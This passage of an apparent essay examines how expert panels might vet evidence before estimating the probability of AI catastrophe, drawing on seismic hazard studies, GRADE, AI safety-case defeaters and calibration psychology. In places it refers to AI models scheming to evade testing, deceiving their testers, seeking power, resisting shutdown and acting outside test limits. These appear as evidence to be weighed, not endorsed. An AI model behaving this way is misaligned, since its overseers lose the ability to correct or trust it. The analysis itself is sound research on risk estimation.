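Each challenge in step 3 can catch a fault that the others miss. A source is reliable if its own narrow claim is probably true, and relevant if that claim bears on the event in the question. It is independent if it adds something that the other sources haven't already contributed. It can tell the hypotheses apart if its likelihood ratio is well away from 1. Figures for AI companies' spending, for instance, may be accurate and relevant, but companies might spend just as heavily whether or not catastrophe is coming. (Intelligence analysts ask much the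 same question when they weigh evidence against rival explanations, and researchers have run trials of their methods.)

A simple rule for step 4 would be to discard any source that is unreliable or doesn't help distinguish between the hypotheses, discount any that fails only on relevance or independence, and keep the rest. Agreeing on the rule in advance makes it harder for people to apply high standards only to evidence they dislike.

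The second elicitation, in step 7, shows how much discarding sources changed the estimates. It also gives a usable estimate to readers who think the panel discarded too much. But participants can't forget a source just because the panel discarded it, so it may already have influenced their first estimate. Organisers could get a cleaner comparison by giving the full list to one group and the vetted list to another, if they could find enough experts for both.

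### The SSHAC process for earthquakes

Engineers who build a nuclear plant need to know how often the ground beneath it is likely to shake violently. The data are too sparse to settle this, so they rely partly on expert judgement. In the 1980s, two major studies used expert judgement to assess nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States and reached significantly different results. In response, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Department of Energy and an industry research institute sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which devised the process now known by its initials. The NRC's current guidance, *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), sets out four levels of study. The third level, described here, is among the more demanding.

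A SSHAC study separates evaluation from integration. In the evaluation stage, a team of usually five or more experts gathers all the data, models and methods that might be relevant. At a first workshop, specialists present data without arguing for any interpretation. At a second, "proponents" argue for particular models and the team questions their assumptions and weak points. The organisers are supposed to invite the developers of controversial models too, and if a proponent can't come, the team's leader should argue for the model instead.

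In the integration stage, the team builds its own model of the hazard, usually a logic tree in which each branch is a rival assumption with a weight. The model is meant to represent the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations", which are the best estimate, the shape of the distribution around it, and the distribution's upper and lower limits. A review panel follows the work from the start, challenges a draft of the model at a third workshop, and writes a letter saying whether the team followed the process and justified its choices. The reviewers don't have to agree with the model.

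Team members can't act as advocates while they evaluate, even for models they developed themselves. They may switch to advocating for a session if everyone knows they are doing so, but they must then return to being impartial. According to the NRC, some experts have used such a session to point out weaknesses in their own models, or even to propose that the team reject them. This practice might be useful for evaluating arguments about AI catastrophe, since the people who know an argument best have often spent years defending it.

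SSHAC teams discard some evidence. The NRC tells them to remove any interpretation they find indefensible, rather than keep it at a low weight merely to include everyone's ideas. One reason is that a low weight can have a large effect on the result. Suppose the credible models of a site all imply a 1 in 100,000 chance of severe shaking each year, but the team gives a 2% weight to a model it doesn't believe, which implies a 1 in 100 chance. The weighted average rises to about 21 in 100,000, and nearly all of it comes from that one model. Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe have the same weakness, since most of a person's estimate can come from a small weight on an argument that implies catastrophe is nearly certain.

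The NRC warns that experts' distributions tend to be too narrow, because people underestimate their own uncertainty and may consider only published models. It also opposes rejecting data just because nobody can verify that their collectors followed a formal quality programme. SSHAC teams therefore have to justify each exclusion in writing, but they decide case by case, without a strict rule for discarding evidence.

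The process also includes an unusual precaution against anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one sees. Analysts often run rough calculations early to find out which assumptions matter most. The NRC suggests dividing the results by a base case before showing them to the team, so that experts can learn, for example, that one assumption doubles the hazard without learning what the hazard is. The NRC also treats existing estimates for the same site as anchors to guard against. These precautions would be hard to copy for AI catastrophe, because most participants will have seen dozens of p(doom) figures and some will have published their own.

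A study at this level needs three workshops and usually at least three working meetings, typically of three to five days each. By comparison, the experts who judged how much AI would help criminals to write malware had five minutes to discuss each puzzle. The NRC thinks the longer process is necessary because experts should learn during a study. It says classical elicitation instead assumes that they arrive already able to answer the questions.

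The NRC says there is "no quantitative test" that a team has captured the defensible interpretations, and that nobody would need a SSHAC study if there were one. Confidence in the results comes from having followed the process and satisfied the reviewers. Regulators have good reasons to accept that, but it isn't evidence that the process produces calibrated estimates. Seismologists also start with earthquake catalogues, fault maps and physical models of shaking, and forecasters of AI catastrophe have nothing comparable.

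### GRADE in medicine

Medical reviewers often have many studies of the same treatment, and they use a shared checklist to judge them. GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a system for rating how certain a body of evidence makes us about a particular outcome, such as survival after a cardiac arrest. Reviewers typically start randomised trials at "high" and lower the rating to "moderate", "low" or "very low" for problems of five kinds:

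- Risk of bias: the researchers ran the studies in ways that could distort the results.
- Inconsistency: the studies disagree and nobody can explain why.
- Indirectness: the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those in the question.
- Imprecision: the studies are too small to give a clear answer.
- Publication bias: studies with unwelcome or dull results are probably missing.

Reviewers can also raise a rating. *Guidelines on diagnosis and management of gastroesophageal reflux disease*, an Italian guideline on treating children, mentions very large effects and effects that grow with the dose as possible grounds. A good review also records the reasons for its ratings. *Comparative Effectiveness of Amiodarone Versus Lidocaine as Antiarrhythmic Therapy for Cardiac Arrest*, which compares two heart drugs, gives the reason for every downgrade in an appendix, so a reader who rejects a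 downgrade can work out what the rating would have been without it.

Reviewers apply GRADE differently, so it doesn't fully supply the strict rule that SSHAC lacks. One common measure of inconsistency is I², roughly the share of the variation between studies that reflects real differences rather than chance. *Effects of Aerobic Exercise on Endogenous Estrogens and Body Composition in Women* generally lowered the rating by one level if an I² of 50% or more remained unexplained. The threshold was 25% in *The psychological characteristics behind talented soccer players* and 75% in *Effect of experimental and clinical pain on the spatial distribution*, a review of muscle activity. Evidence with an unexplained I² of 60% would therefore lose a level in the first two reviews but not in the third.

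The football reviewers also ignored publication bias, because of doubts about how to interpret it, and marked evidence down for imprecision if a comparison had fewer than 800 participants. The pain reviewers considered sample size only when it was below 300. All of these reviewers were careful, and they fixed and published their rules. A fixed rule makes a reviewer consistent across sources, but another reviewer may choose a different one.

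Reviewers who applied GRADE to AI catastrophe would probably give every source the same rating. All the evidence is indirect, since it comes from today's systems, smaller harms or other technologies. The football reviewers rated evidence "very low" whenever they had too few trials to combine, and there are no trials of human extinction. A rating of "very low" might be fair, but it wouldn't help anyone choose between a probability of 1% and one of 30%. GRADE also has no step for discarding evidence. Reviewers use a low rating to warn readers about evidence that stays in the review.

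### Defeaters in AI safety cases

AI companies and regulators are exploring a more adversarial kind of vetting. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. It breaks one large claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to the smallest. A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tries out Assurance 2.0, an existing method for handling defeaters, on the claim that deploying an AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk".

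One branch of that argument is that if criminals used the system for a new kind of cyberattack, the company could find out and take the system offline within seven days. This depends on three smaller claims: monitoring would detect the attack within a day, staff would revise the safety case within another five, and the company would switch the system off within one more. A defeater for the first claim is that victims may keep serious attacks secret. A defeater for the third is that the company would lose money by switching off its product, so it might ignore its own emergency plan.

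Barrett and colleagues worry that developers who write a safety case want it to succeed. The researchers would therefore have people who want the case to fail search for defeaters, or reasons to doubt it, much as a court relies on both a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The case's writers would first imagine that it had failed and ask why. Their colleagues who didn't help write it would then look for flaws, followed by outsiders. The researchers hope the opposite biases will roughly cancel out. This seems optimistic when one side knows much more than the other, as a developer usually does about its own system.

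Until investigators have dealt with a defeater, the claim it attacks counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it. If they refute the defeater, the claim stands. If they sustain it, the developer has to change the system or the argument. A minor doubt that nobody can remove may stay in the record as a residual doubt, but somebody must assess and explicitly accept it.

A claim can still be true when an argument for it fails. If an argument that a system is safe fails, we lose a reason to think it safe but don't necessarily gain a reason to think it dangerous. Likewise, a panel that discards a bad argument for AI catastrophe has not found evidence of safety.

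Barrett and colleagues leave open whether refuting a defeater should only restore the earlier confidence in the claim or raise it further. It seems reasonable for confidence to rise further if the challenge had a real chance of succeeding. If the challengers were friendly or badly informed, their failure is weak evidence for the claim.

The method can also turn the surviving claims into a number. The branch about the seven-day response rests on seven components, namely the evidence for each of the three smaller claims and four statements that connect the parts of the argument. If they are independent and all of them have to hold, the confidence in the branch is their product. With illustrative values of 60%, 90% and 80% for the evidence, and somewhat uncertain connecting statements, Barrett and colleagues got about 20%. To reach 95%, each component would need a probability p such that

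p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.993

An expert would have to be 99.3% sure of every component, including a prediction about what executives will do in a crisis. The full safety case has many more parts than this branch, so it would require still higher confidence in each. Every uncertain claim added to the calculation lowers the total, so a more thorough case ends up with a lower one. The parts also aren't independent, because they share staff and budgets.

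To estimate how likely each defeater was to hold, Barrett and colleagues ran a Delphi study in which 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, acted as the experts. The average estimate was 69% for attacks staying secret and 67% for reluctance to switch off, but only 19% for AI models scheming to get around the extra training used in testing them. Across ten repetitions, the standard deviation for each defeater was between 4 and 7 percentage points. The method is therefore fairly repeatable, but it may still be inaccurate because 50 copies of one model can all make the same mistake. Barrett and colleagues conclude that credible numbers are hard to get but that trying to produce them improves the safety case.

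None of these numbers is a probability of catastrophe. Having 20% confidence in the seven-day claim means that the argument for it is weak, not that there is an 80% chance of disaster. Most slow responses to a cyberattack would be far from catastrophic. To use defeaters when estimating the probability of AI catastrophe, a panel would need some challengers to attack the reasons for a high estimate and others to attack the reasons for a low one.

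### Asking for the number first

SSHAC teams study the evidence before they settle on a result. AI Impacts' *Interviews on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims* used the reverse order. After researchers introduced themselves, the interviewers asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They then asked which evidence for existential risk the researcher found most convincing, and finally asked for a summary of the evidence overall. They spent most of the time on the question about convincing evidence, with follow-ups about, for example, whether AI systems hide their real aims or seek power.

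Someone who has just said "30%" has a motive to describe evidence strong enough to justify it. Interviewees were also asked for the best evidence for the risk, but not for evidence against it. All of them were already worried about AI and worked at least part of the time on reducing the danger. AI Impacts acknowledges that its interviewees have an incentive to interpret the evidence as strong, and says that readers should treat the interviews as a collection of evidence for AI risk claims, not an unbiased review. Asking for the probability before the evidence is reasonable when the purpose is to collect such evidence, but it would be a poor choice for vetting it.

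The interviewers could have learned more by asking for the probability again at the end. If an hour of discussing the evidence never changed anyone's number, that would suggest either that the researchers had already taken everything into account or that their numbers didn't depend much on the evidence they cited. Asking only at the end would help less than it might seem, because a researcher with a well-known p(doom) arrives with that number already in mind. The NRC similarly advises against writing up preliminary models in detail, because experts who have put a lot of work into an early answer become reluctant to change it.

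No published elicitation of AI catastrophe probabilities appears to have used the whole vetting procedure, with a fixed rule for discarding sources and a second estimate with those sources restored. Claims about how vetting would affect these probabilities therefore rest on results from other fields.

### Five sources and two vetters

In an invented example, Dana and Eli have to estimate the probability that, by 2050, AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They agree on a list of five sources and on the simple rule for step 4. Under this rule, they discard any source that fails on reliability or on telling the hypotheses apart, and give less weight to one that fails only on relevance or independence.

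They start with surveys of researchers, which supposedly show that people who know AI well put the risk at 5% or 10%. Dana doubts that the surveys measure expert opinion, because only about a tenth of the people contacted took part in the latest one and the answers vary with the wording of the questions. Eli accepts them as a rough record of what researchers think, but he objects to counting them in full. He says the researchers formed their opinions from the same arguments, experiments and incidents that appear further down the list, so that evidence would be counted twice.

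Conceptual arguments for misalignment are harder to judge. A typical one is that almost any long-term goal gives an AI system reasons to gain power and resist shutdown, since both would help it achieve the goal. Dana considers such reasoning unreliable because nobody can check it against observations of the systems it describes, and any step in a chain of plausible steps could be wrong. Eli points out that no other source on the list deals directly with systems more capable than people, which are the ones he thinks could kill a tenth of humanity. He has challenged each premise as he would in a safety case, and found reasons for doubt but none strong enough to reject the argument.

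Dana thinks historical analogies can't be used to tell the hypotheses apart, since anyone can find one for either conclusion. Humans have wiped out many less intelligent species, but people have also predicted that new technologies would cause disasters that never came. Eli thinks the analogies provide some evidence about what happens when a more capable group meets a weaker one, although software isn't much like a species. Dana might reconsider if they chose a class of comparisons before looking at how the cases turned out.

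Another source of evidence is laboratory findings of misbehaviour, such as AI models that deceive their testers. Dana likes these because other teams can repeat the experiments, and she would expect fewer such results if present methods reliably produced honest systems, though she worries that the scenarios are artificial. Eli suspects that researchers keep trying scenarios until a model misbehaves and then publish that one, so the literature would look much the same even if AI were safe. A GRADE reviewer would call this publication bias. A public record of every scenario tried, including those in which the model behaved well, could settle whether he is right.

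The last source is the incidents in 2026 in which AI agents acted outside the limits of their tests. Dana considers these the best evidence available because nobody staged the misbehaviour, and she thinks it would be much rarer if developers were on course to keep control of their systems. Eli agrees with the sceptical colleague in the earlier Hugging Face example and expects such incidents in safe worlds too.

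The rule then gives these decisions:

| Source | Dana | Eli |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of researchers | Discard (reliability) | Discount (independence) |
| Conceptual arguments for misalignment | Discard (reliability) | Keep |
| Historical analogies | Discard (telling hypotheses apart) | Discount (relevance) |
| Laboratory findings of misbehaviour | Discount (relevance) | Discard (telling hypotheses apart) |
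| Incidents in 2026 | Keep | Discard (telling hypotheses apart) |

Dana and Eli began with the same list and the same rule, and ended with no source in common. The example is deliberately extreme, but none of their decisions is silly. Dana trusts what people have observed and is wary of reasoning about systems that don't exist yet. Eli thinks observations of present systems reveal little about future ones. They each sorted the evidence according to their side of this old disagreement about AI risk, and the vetting procedure did not resolve it.

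A SSHAC team would hear proponents of both positions and, if both held up, give each a weighted branch of the logic tree instead of choosing between them. It would discard only what neither Dana nor Eli could defend, so it would discard nothing on this list. The resulting range of probabilities would be wider than Dana or Eli would give alone, and would probably better reflect the actual uncertainty.

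The list itself also needs vetting. People usually cite these sources, apart from some of the analogies, as reasons to worry. If every source on a list raises the estimate, discarding any of them can only lower it, however fairly the panel applies its rule. Dana and Eli should have added sources that lower the estimate, such as the years in which millions of people have used AI systems without a catastrophe, and challenged them just as hard.

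In the final step, the experts would estimate again with the discarded sources restored, to test whether they really consider those sources uninformative. If Eli does, restoring the incidents shouldn't change his estimate. If it rises from 4% to 7%, either the incidents are affecting him in a way he can't justify, or he thinks they carry some information and should have given them less weight instead of discarding them.

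## The case that vetting improves calibration

Dana and Eli disagreed about almost every source, but supporters of vetting don't need everyone to discard the same ones. They claim that people misuse evidence in predictable ways. We trust vivid cases too much, get distracted by irrelevant details, grow confident because there is a lot of material, overlook evidence against our views, and count one argument several times. If such errors push probabilities away from the true frequencies, a procedure that catches them should bring the probabilities closer.

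Decades of research support the claim that vetting the evidence first improves calibration, but almost all of it comes from outside AI. Participants in the psychology studies predicted students' grades, picked the winners of football games or answered quiz questions, and the best argument about extreme risks concerns particle accelerators.

### Striking evidence and reliable evidence

In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992), Griffin and Tversky argued that people attend too much to the strength of evidence (how extreme it is) and too little to its weight (how reliable it is), which makes them overconfident in some situations and underconfident in others. In their terms, a glowing reference from a teacher who barely remembers the student would have high strength but low weight.

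Their main experiment used an imaginary coin that lands on one side 60% of the time when someone spins it. Students saw the results of some spins and judged how likely it was that the coin favoured heads. If heads and tails are equally likely to be the favoured side at the start, each head multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5. Only the surplus of heads over tails matters:

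posterior odds = 1.5^(heads − tails)

Three heads in three spins give odds of about 3.4 to 1, or a probability of 77%. Nineteen heads and 14 tails give odds of about 7.6 to 1, or 88%. The longer series is the better evidence, but the students were much more confident after the three straight heads, where the share of heads was more striking (100% rather than 58%).

A transcript in which a chatbot threatens its user is like the three heads in a row, and thousands of dull test results that lean slightly one way are like the 33 spins. Asking how reliable a source is, separately from what it seems to show, makes a panel think about weight. But discarding sources can fix only half of this error. It removes the vivid transcript, but people will still give the dull results too little influence unless the panel examines them properly.

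The distinction also seems to matter outside questionnaires. *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets* (Nelson, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2001) reports two experiments in which the strength and weight of information affected trading, prices and participants' wealth in laboratory markets.

### Irrelevant details

In 1981, the psychologists Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Robert Lemley asked people to predict a student's grades. People who knew only that he studied three hours a week predicted poor grades. Those who also learned something irrelevant, such as how many plants he kept, predicted grades closer to the average. Psychologists call this the dilution effect. Nisbett and Zukier argue that it happens because people judge by resemblance. A student who hardly studies resembles our picture of someone who fails, and irrelevant details about him weaken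 that resemblance.

Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, repeated the experiment with 160 undergraduates at Berkeley. They used details that at least 80% of a separate group of students had rated worthless for predicting grades, such as that the student described himself as cheerful. Predictions typically strayed from the average grade of 3.0 by 0.58 grade points when participants saw only the hours of study, and by 0.32 when the useless details were added.

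Half the students expected to explain their impressions afterwards in a recorded interview. This made them try so hard to find meaning in the useless details that their predictions went from 0.62 points away from the average to only 0.11. One decided that the cheerfulness of the student being assessed was a sign of superficiality, which would hurt his grades. Another took his occasional games of tennis as a sign of energy, which would help them. Organisers of expert elicitations routinely ask people to justify their answers, which could make the estimates worse if irrelevant sources stay on the list.

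Asking experts to keep the relevance of each source in mind may not be enough either. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, Kemmelmeier (2004) found across three experiments, with 259 participants in total, that explicit instructions to distinguish useful from useless information did not reduce dilution. The dilution disappeared only when participants removed the useless items before making a judgement. This is the most direct experimental support for discarding sources instead of only examining them.

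The dilution effect may not be robust. In *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022) published their plan in advance, recruited 796 participants and found no dilution in predictions of grades. Tetlock and Boettger's basic comparison used 40 students. The effect may also depend on which details people see. In *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, Peters and Rothbart argue that details weaken a prediction when they make the person fit the stereotype less well and can strengthen it when they make the person fit better. If so, a useless detail can push an estimate in either direction. A panel would still have a reason to remove it, but couldn't predict whether removing it would raise or lower the estimate.

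### More information and more confidence

In 1965, Stuart Oskamp had psychologists and other participants read a patient's life history in four parts and answer questions about him as they went. Their average confidence was 33% at first, fairly close to their accuracy. By the end, more than 90% of them were overconfident, although the extra reading had not significantly improved their answers.

Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, found a similar pattern in three studies. In one, experts on college football predicted the winners of games without knowing which teams were playing. They began with six statistics and received six more at a time until they had 30. According to The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011), accuracy rose from 63% to 67%, while average confidence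 rose from 68% to 79%, so the gap between them grew from 5 to 12 percentage points. Tsai and her co-authors suggest that people don't allow for their limited ability to use the extra information.

The football experts did get slightly better at picking winners, though, and this complicates the case for a shorter list. Suppose, to simplify, that they had stated their average confidence for every game. With six statistics, the Brier score would be the squared calibration gap plus the uncertainty that remains:

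(0.68 − 0.63)² + 0.63 × 0.37 ≈ 0.236

With 30 statistics, it would be:

(0.79 − 0.67)² + 0.67 × 0.33 ≈ 0.236

The gain in accuracy and the loss in calibration almost exactly cancel, so taking away 24 statistics would have improved the experts' calibration but not their forecasts overall.

In Hall, Ariss and Todorov's *The illusion of knowledge*, participants predicting a basketball game all saw the win record and the half-time score. Half also saw the teams' names, and they were more confident and less accurate than the rest. The name of a famous AI laboratory on a report, or of a famous researcher on an argument, might have the same effect. Organisers could easily hide such names, but this would work only if participants didn't already recognise the source.

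*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017), the largest study of confidence over time, is more encouraging about human judgement and so less helpful to the case for vetting. It analysed 494,552 forecasts of world events by 2,860 people over three years. As more information came in, the forecasters' confidence rose at about the same rate as their accuracy, and their overconfidence stayed at around 3 percentage points. An hour of training halved that overconfidence over the following year.

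These forecasters got practice, training and regular feedback. The political experts in Tetlock's earlier research had little of this, and they were persistently overconfident. People who estimate the probability of AI catastrophe are in much the same position, since none of their forecasts about extinction has come due. Extra reading could therefore inflate their confidence more than it did in the competition, though nobody has measured this.

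### Reasons against one's own answer

Vetting also makes people look for objections, and the best evidence that this helps comes from Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*. They gave volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. For the first ten questions, the volunteers simply chose an answer and stated the probability that it was right. For the next ten, they first had to write down every reason they could find for and against both answers, and rate how strong each reason was. The results cover 68 people:

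| Measure | Without listing reasons | After listing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Average confidence | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Overconfidence | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Calibration error | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| Resolution | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 |

Koriat and his co-authors called the second calibration result one of the best they had ever observed. Better calibration accounted for a little under half of the improvement in the Brier score. The rest came from better resolution and more correct answers, but neither of those gains was statistically significant on its own, so they could be due to chance. Participants received no feedback between the two sets of questions.

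A second experiment, with 200 volunteers, tested which reasons had helped. After choosing an answer, one group wrote down the best reason for it, another wrote the best reason against it, and a third wrote one of each. Writing a supporting reason did not improve calibration, presumably because people had already thought of it. Writing a contrary reason reduced the calibration error from 0.015 to 0.009. The group that wrote one of each did not improve significantly, and its contrary reasons were often weak qualifications of the supporting ones.

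That last result suggests that a vetting form asking for both strengths and weaknesses might collect some real strengths but only mild weaknesses. Even people who had written down serious objections in the first experiment didn't use them much when deciding between, say, 70% and 90%. Their confidence on a question rose with the strength of the reasons for their answer (a correlation of 0.56 for reasons directly in its favour) and was practically unrelated to the strength of the reasons against it. Listing objections seems to have made them less confident in general without teaching them to weigh particular objections. Having somebody else press the objections, as in debates between forecasters, would probably help.

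Koriat and colleagues' volunteers never discarded any evidence, so their experiments support the part of vetting in which people challenge the evidence, but don't show whether any of it should be thrown out. Quiz questions are also easier in one respect, because someone trying to recall a reason why the Sabines might be Indian can draw on things she once learned, whereas reasons for and against an AI catastrophe often concern systems that don't exist.

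### Counting one argument five times

Suppose five experts tell you that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, and all five rely on the same argument. You start at 10%, and the argument deserves a likelihood ratio of 3, which should take you to 25%, as in the Hugging Face example. If you treat each expert as a separate source, you multiply your odds by 3 five times:

posterior odds = (1/9) × 3⁵ = 27

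If you start with a 10% probability of catastrophe, an argument with a likelihood ratio of three should raise it to 25%. Counting the same argument five times raises it to about 96%. Counting an argument repeatedly also exaggerates the effect of reassuring arguments. With a ratio of one-third, counting the argument once lowers 10% to about 3.6%, while counting it five times lowers it to about 0.05%.

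Endorsements from the five experts may still be stronger evidence than an endorsement from one, because the argument is more likely to be sound if each of them looked hard for a flaw and found none. But their endorsements can only remove doubts about the argument. If it would deserve a ratio of 3 when we were sure it was sound, no number of endorsements should raise the ratio above 3.

Averaging people's answers doesn't cause double counting. Five experts who each say 25% average 25%, whether or not they share an argument. If they all started at 10% and each had different, independent evidence, the average would be far too low, because the combined evidence would justify 96%. Moore and colleagues describe a statistical method that pushes a group's combined forecast towards 0 or 1 by an amount that depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. Organisers can tune such a method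 when they have plenty of past questions with known answers. For AI catastrophe they don't, so they would have to use vetting to ask the experts where their views came from.

This part of the case needs no psychology experiment, since the arithmetic follows from Bayes' rule. But nobody has measured how often AI researchers make the mistake. They probably make it at least sometimes, since they read many of the same essays and talk to one another a great deal.

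### An estimate is only as good as its argument

When a physicist calculates that an experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the Earth, she is really giving the probability of disaster if her argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the argument might contain a mistake, and that this possibility can matter far more than the number she calculated. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then:

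P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a 1% chance that her argument fails, and that the risk of disaster is 1% if it does. The probability of disaster is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

or about one in ten thousand. This is 100 times the risk she calculated, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that she is wrong. Making her calculation more precise would be a waste of time. Someone should check the argument.

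A 1% chance that an argument fails is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They distinguish three ways an argument can fail: the background theory is inadequate, the model built on it omits something important, or somebody miscalculates. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model ignored the contribution of one type of lithium. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 megatons.

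The main example is the safety of particle colliders. Before one opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, an influential analysis put the risk that it would create a planet-destroying form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of failing, which is far higher than the risk it estimated. The collider had been running for five years when two researchers noticed a gap in the safety case. It treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but even if planets were often destroyed, only people on surviving planets would be around to consider the question. The corrected estimate was still reassuring, at less than one in a trillion per year.

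It might seem that doubt about an argument could lower the risk just as easily as raise it. Ord and colleagues answer that a probability of one in a million has almost no room to fall, so nearly any alternative is higher. For a probability close to 100%, the same reasoning works in reverse. Estimates in between hardly move. Imagine three people whose arguments about AI each have a 10% chance of failing, and who would say 10% if they lost confidence in the argument:

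| Probability if the argument is sound | Probability after allowing for failure |
|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 1% |
| 5% | 5.5% |
| 99% | 90% |

The reasoning in *Probing the Improbable* is a strong objection to near-certainty that AI catastrophe will or won't happen, but it would barely change Carlsmith's estimate of 5%.

Experts are less likely to be misled by a flawed argument if they have several independent ones. Physicists who worried that the Large Hadron Collider might create dangerous black holes had three reasons for reassurance. The black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they probably couldn't lose their electric charge, which a dangerous one would have to do. And if they could, similar black holes should already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If three arguments each have an independent 1% chance of failing, all three will fail only one time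 in a million, but if five experts repeat one such argument, its chance of failing is still 1%.

Ord and colleagues recommend something close to vetting. One team would try to assess the risk objectively, another would play devil's advocate and try to demonstrate the danger, and the two would repeatedly criticize each other's work. This could show how likely an argument is to fail. It would help less with estimating how large the risk is if the argument fails, which they consider the hardest term in the formula. They say few would dispute that we have very little idea what number to use for the collider. For AI, asking for that number is close to asking for someone's p(doom) again.

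### Which way the estimates should move

If vetting corrects these errors, it should move estimates in particular directions.

| Error | Effect of correcting it | Discarding or examining |
|---|---|---|
| Vivid evidence counts for too much | Vivid cases move the estimate less, and dull but reliable evidence moves it more | Mostly examining |
| Irrelevant details weaken relevant evidence | The estimate moves further from the expert's prior | Discarding |
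| Extra information inflates confidence | The estimate becomes less extreme | Discarding, or not showing the source at all |
| People neglect reasons against their answer | The estimate becomes less extreme | Examining |
| One argument counts several times | The estimate moves back towards the expert's prior | Discarding the duplicates |
| People ignore the chance that an argument is wrong | Estimates near 0% or 100% move inwards | Examining, then discounting |

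Making a forecast less extreme often means raising it. An expert who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 2% is 98% confident that it won't happen, so the reasons against her view are reasons to think catastrophe is more likely. If she takes them seriously, her estimate should rise. Vetting may lower the more alarming forecasts, as some people expect, but it should also raise some of the lowest ones.

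The predictions also conflict, because removing irrelevant details should usually move estimates away from the prior, while removing duplicates should move them back toward it. A proponent of vetting could therefore explain almost any movement afterwards, which makes the claim hard to test unless she says beforehand which errors her panel is likely to make. Even if she predicted the direction correctly, that wouldn't show that calibration had improved.

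The evidence for discarding sources is weaker than the evidence for examining them. The arithmetic clearly supports discarding duplicates, but otherwise the case rests on an effect that a much larger study failed to find and on people predicting basketball games better without the teams' names. It also assumes that experts can ignore a source after reading it, which is doubtful. For now, a sensible panel would challenge every source, count each shared argument once, and discard only what even its supporters agree is irrelevant.

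## The case that vetting only filters the inputs

Someone can accept most of that research and still hold that vetting only filters what goes into an estimate, because each expert then applies the same priors and habits as before. Beard and colleagues mention an extreme case from biology, in which Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used the same simple model as Ron Fouchier to estimate the chance that laboratory work on flu viruses would start a pandemic, but got answers that differed from his by a factor of more than ten million.

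The case is stronger if discarding is a poor filter. Consider an expert whose prior probability of a defined AI catastrophe is 5%. She reads about an experiment whose result had an 80% chance of appearing if catastrophe is coming and a 20% chance if it is not. Taken at face value, this likelihood ratio of 4 would raise her estimate to 17.4%. But she thinks there is an even chance that the experiment is uninformative, in which case the result had a 50% chance of appearing either way. Averaging the two possibilities, as in the Hugging Face example, gives the result a 65% chance of appearing if catastrophe is coming and a 35% chance if it is not. The ratio falls to about 1.9, and her estimate to 8.9%. If she discards the experiment, her estimate should return to 5%.

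### What people go on using after they discard it

Going back to 5% is harder than it sounds. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) gave 60 schoolgirls and 144 female undergraduates an unfamiliar task, telling real suicide notes from fake ones. They told each participant she had done well or badly, and later admitted they had chosen the result at random beforehand. Participants told they had done well still thought they were better at the task than those told they had done badly, an effect psychologists call belief perseverance. In the second experiment, observers who had watched everything, including the admission, made the same mistake about the people they watched.

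Explaining a belief seems to make it harder to give up. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, showed people two case studies suggesting either that risk-takers make better firefighters or that they make worse ones, and asked some of them to explain the connection in writing. The beliefs persisted after people learned that the case studies were fictitious, and the explanations were probably part of the reason. The vetting procedure described earlier risks the same effect, because the panel writes down what each source's supporters take it to show before deciding whether to discard it.

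Judges ask jurors to do the same thing when they tell them to disregard something they have already heard. Lawyers have long doubted that jurors can. Sklansky (2013), in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other*, collects their metaphors, including a court's remark that nobody can throw a skunk into the jury box and then instruct the jurors not to smell it. Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants and found that inadmissible evidence still shifted verdicts toward the side it favored after the instruction to disregard it. They called the remaining effect "small" but "quite robust", in a passage quoted in Stetson University's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* (2025).

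They also found that evidence had a significant effect on verdicts when a lawyer contested it and the judge admitted it. Vetting might similarly increase the influence of the sources that survive. If a panel spends half an hour attacking an experiment and then keeps it, the debate draws attention to the experiment, and members may give it more weight than if nobody had objected.

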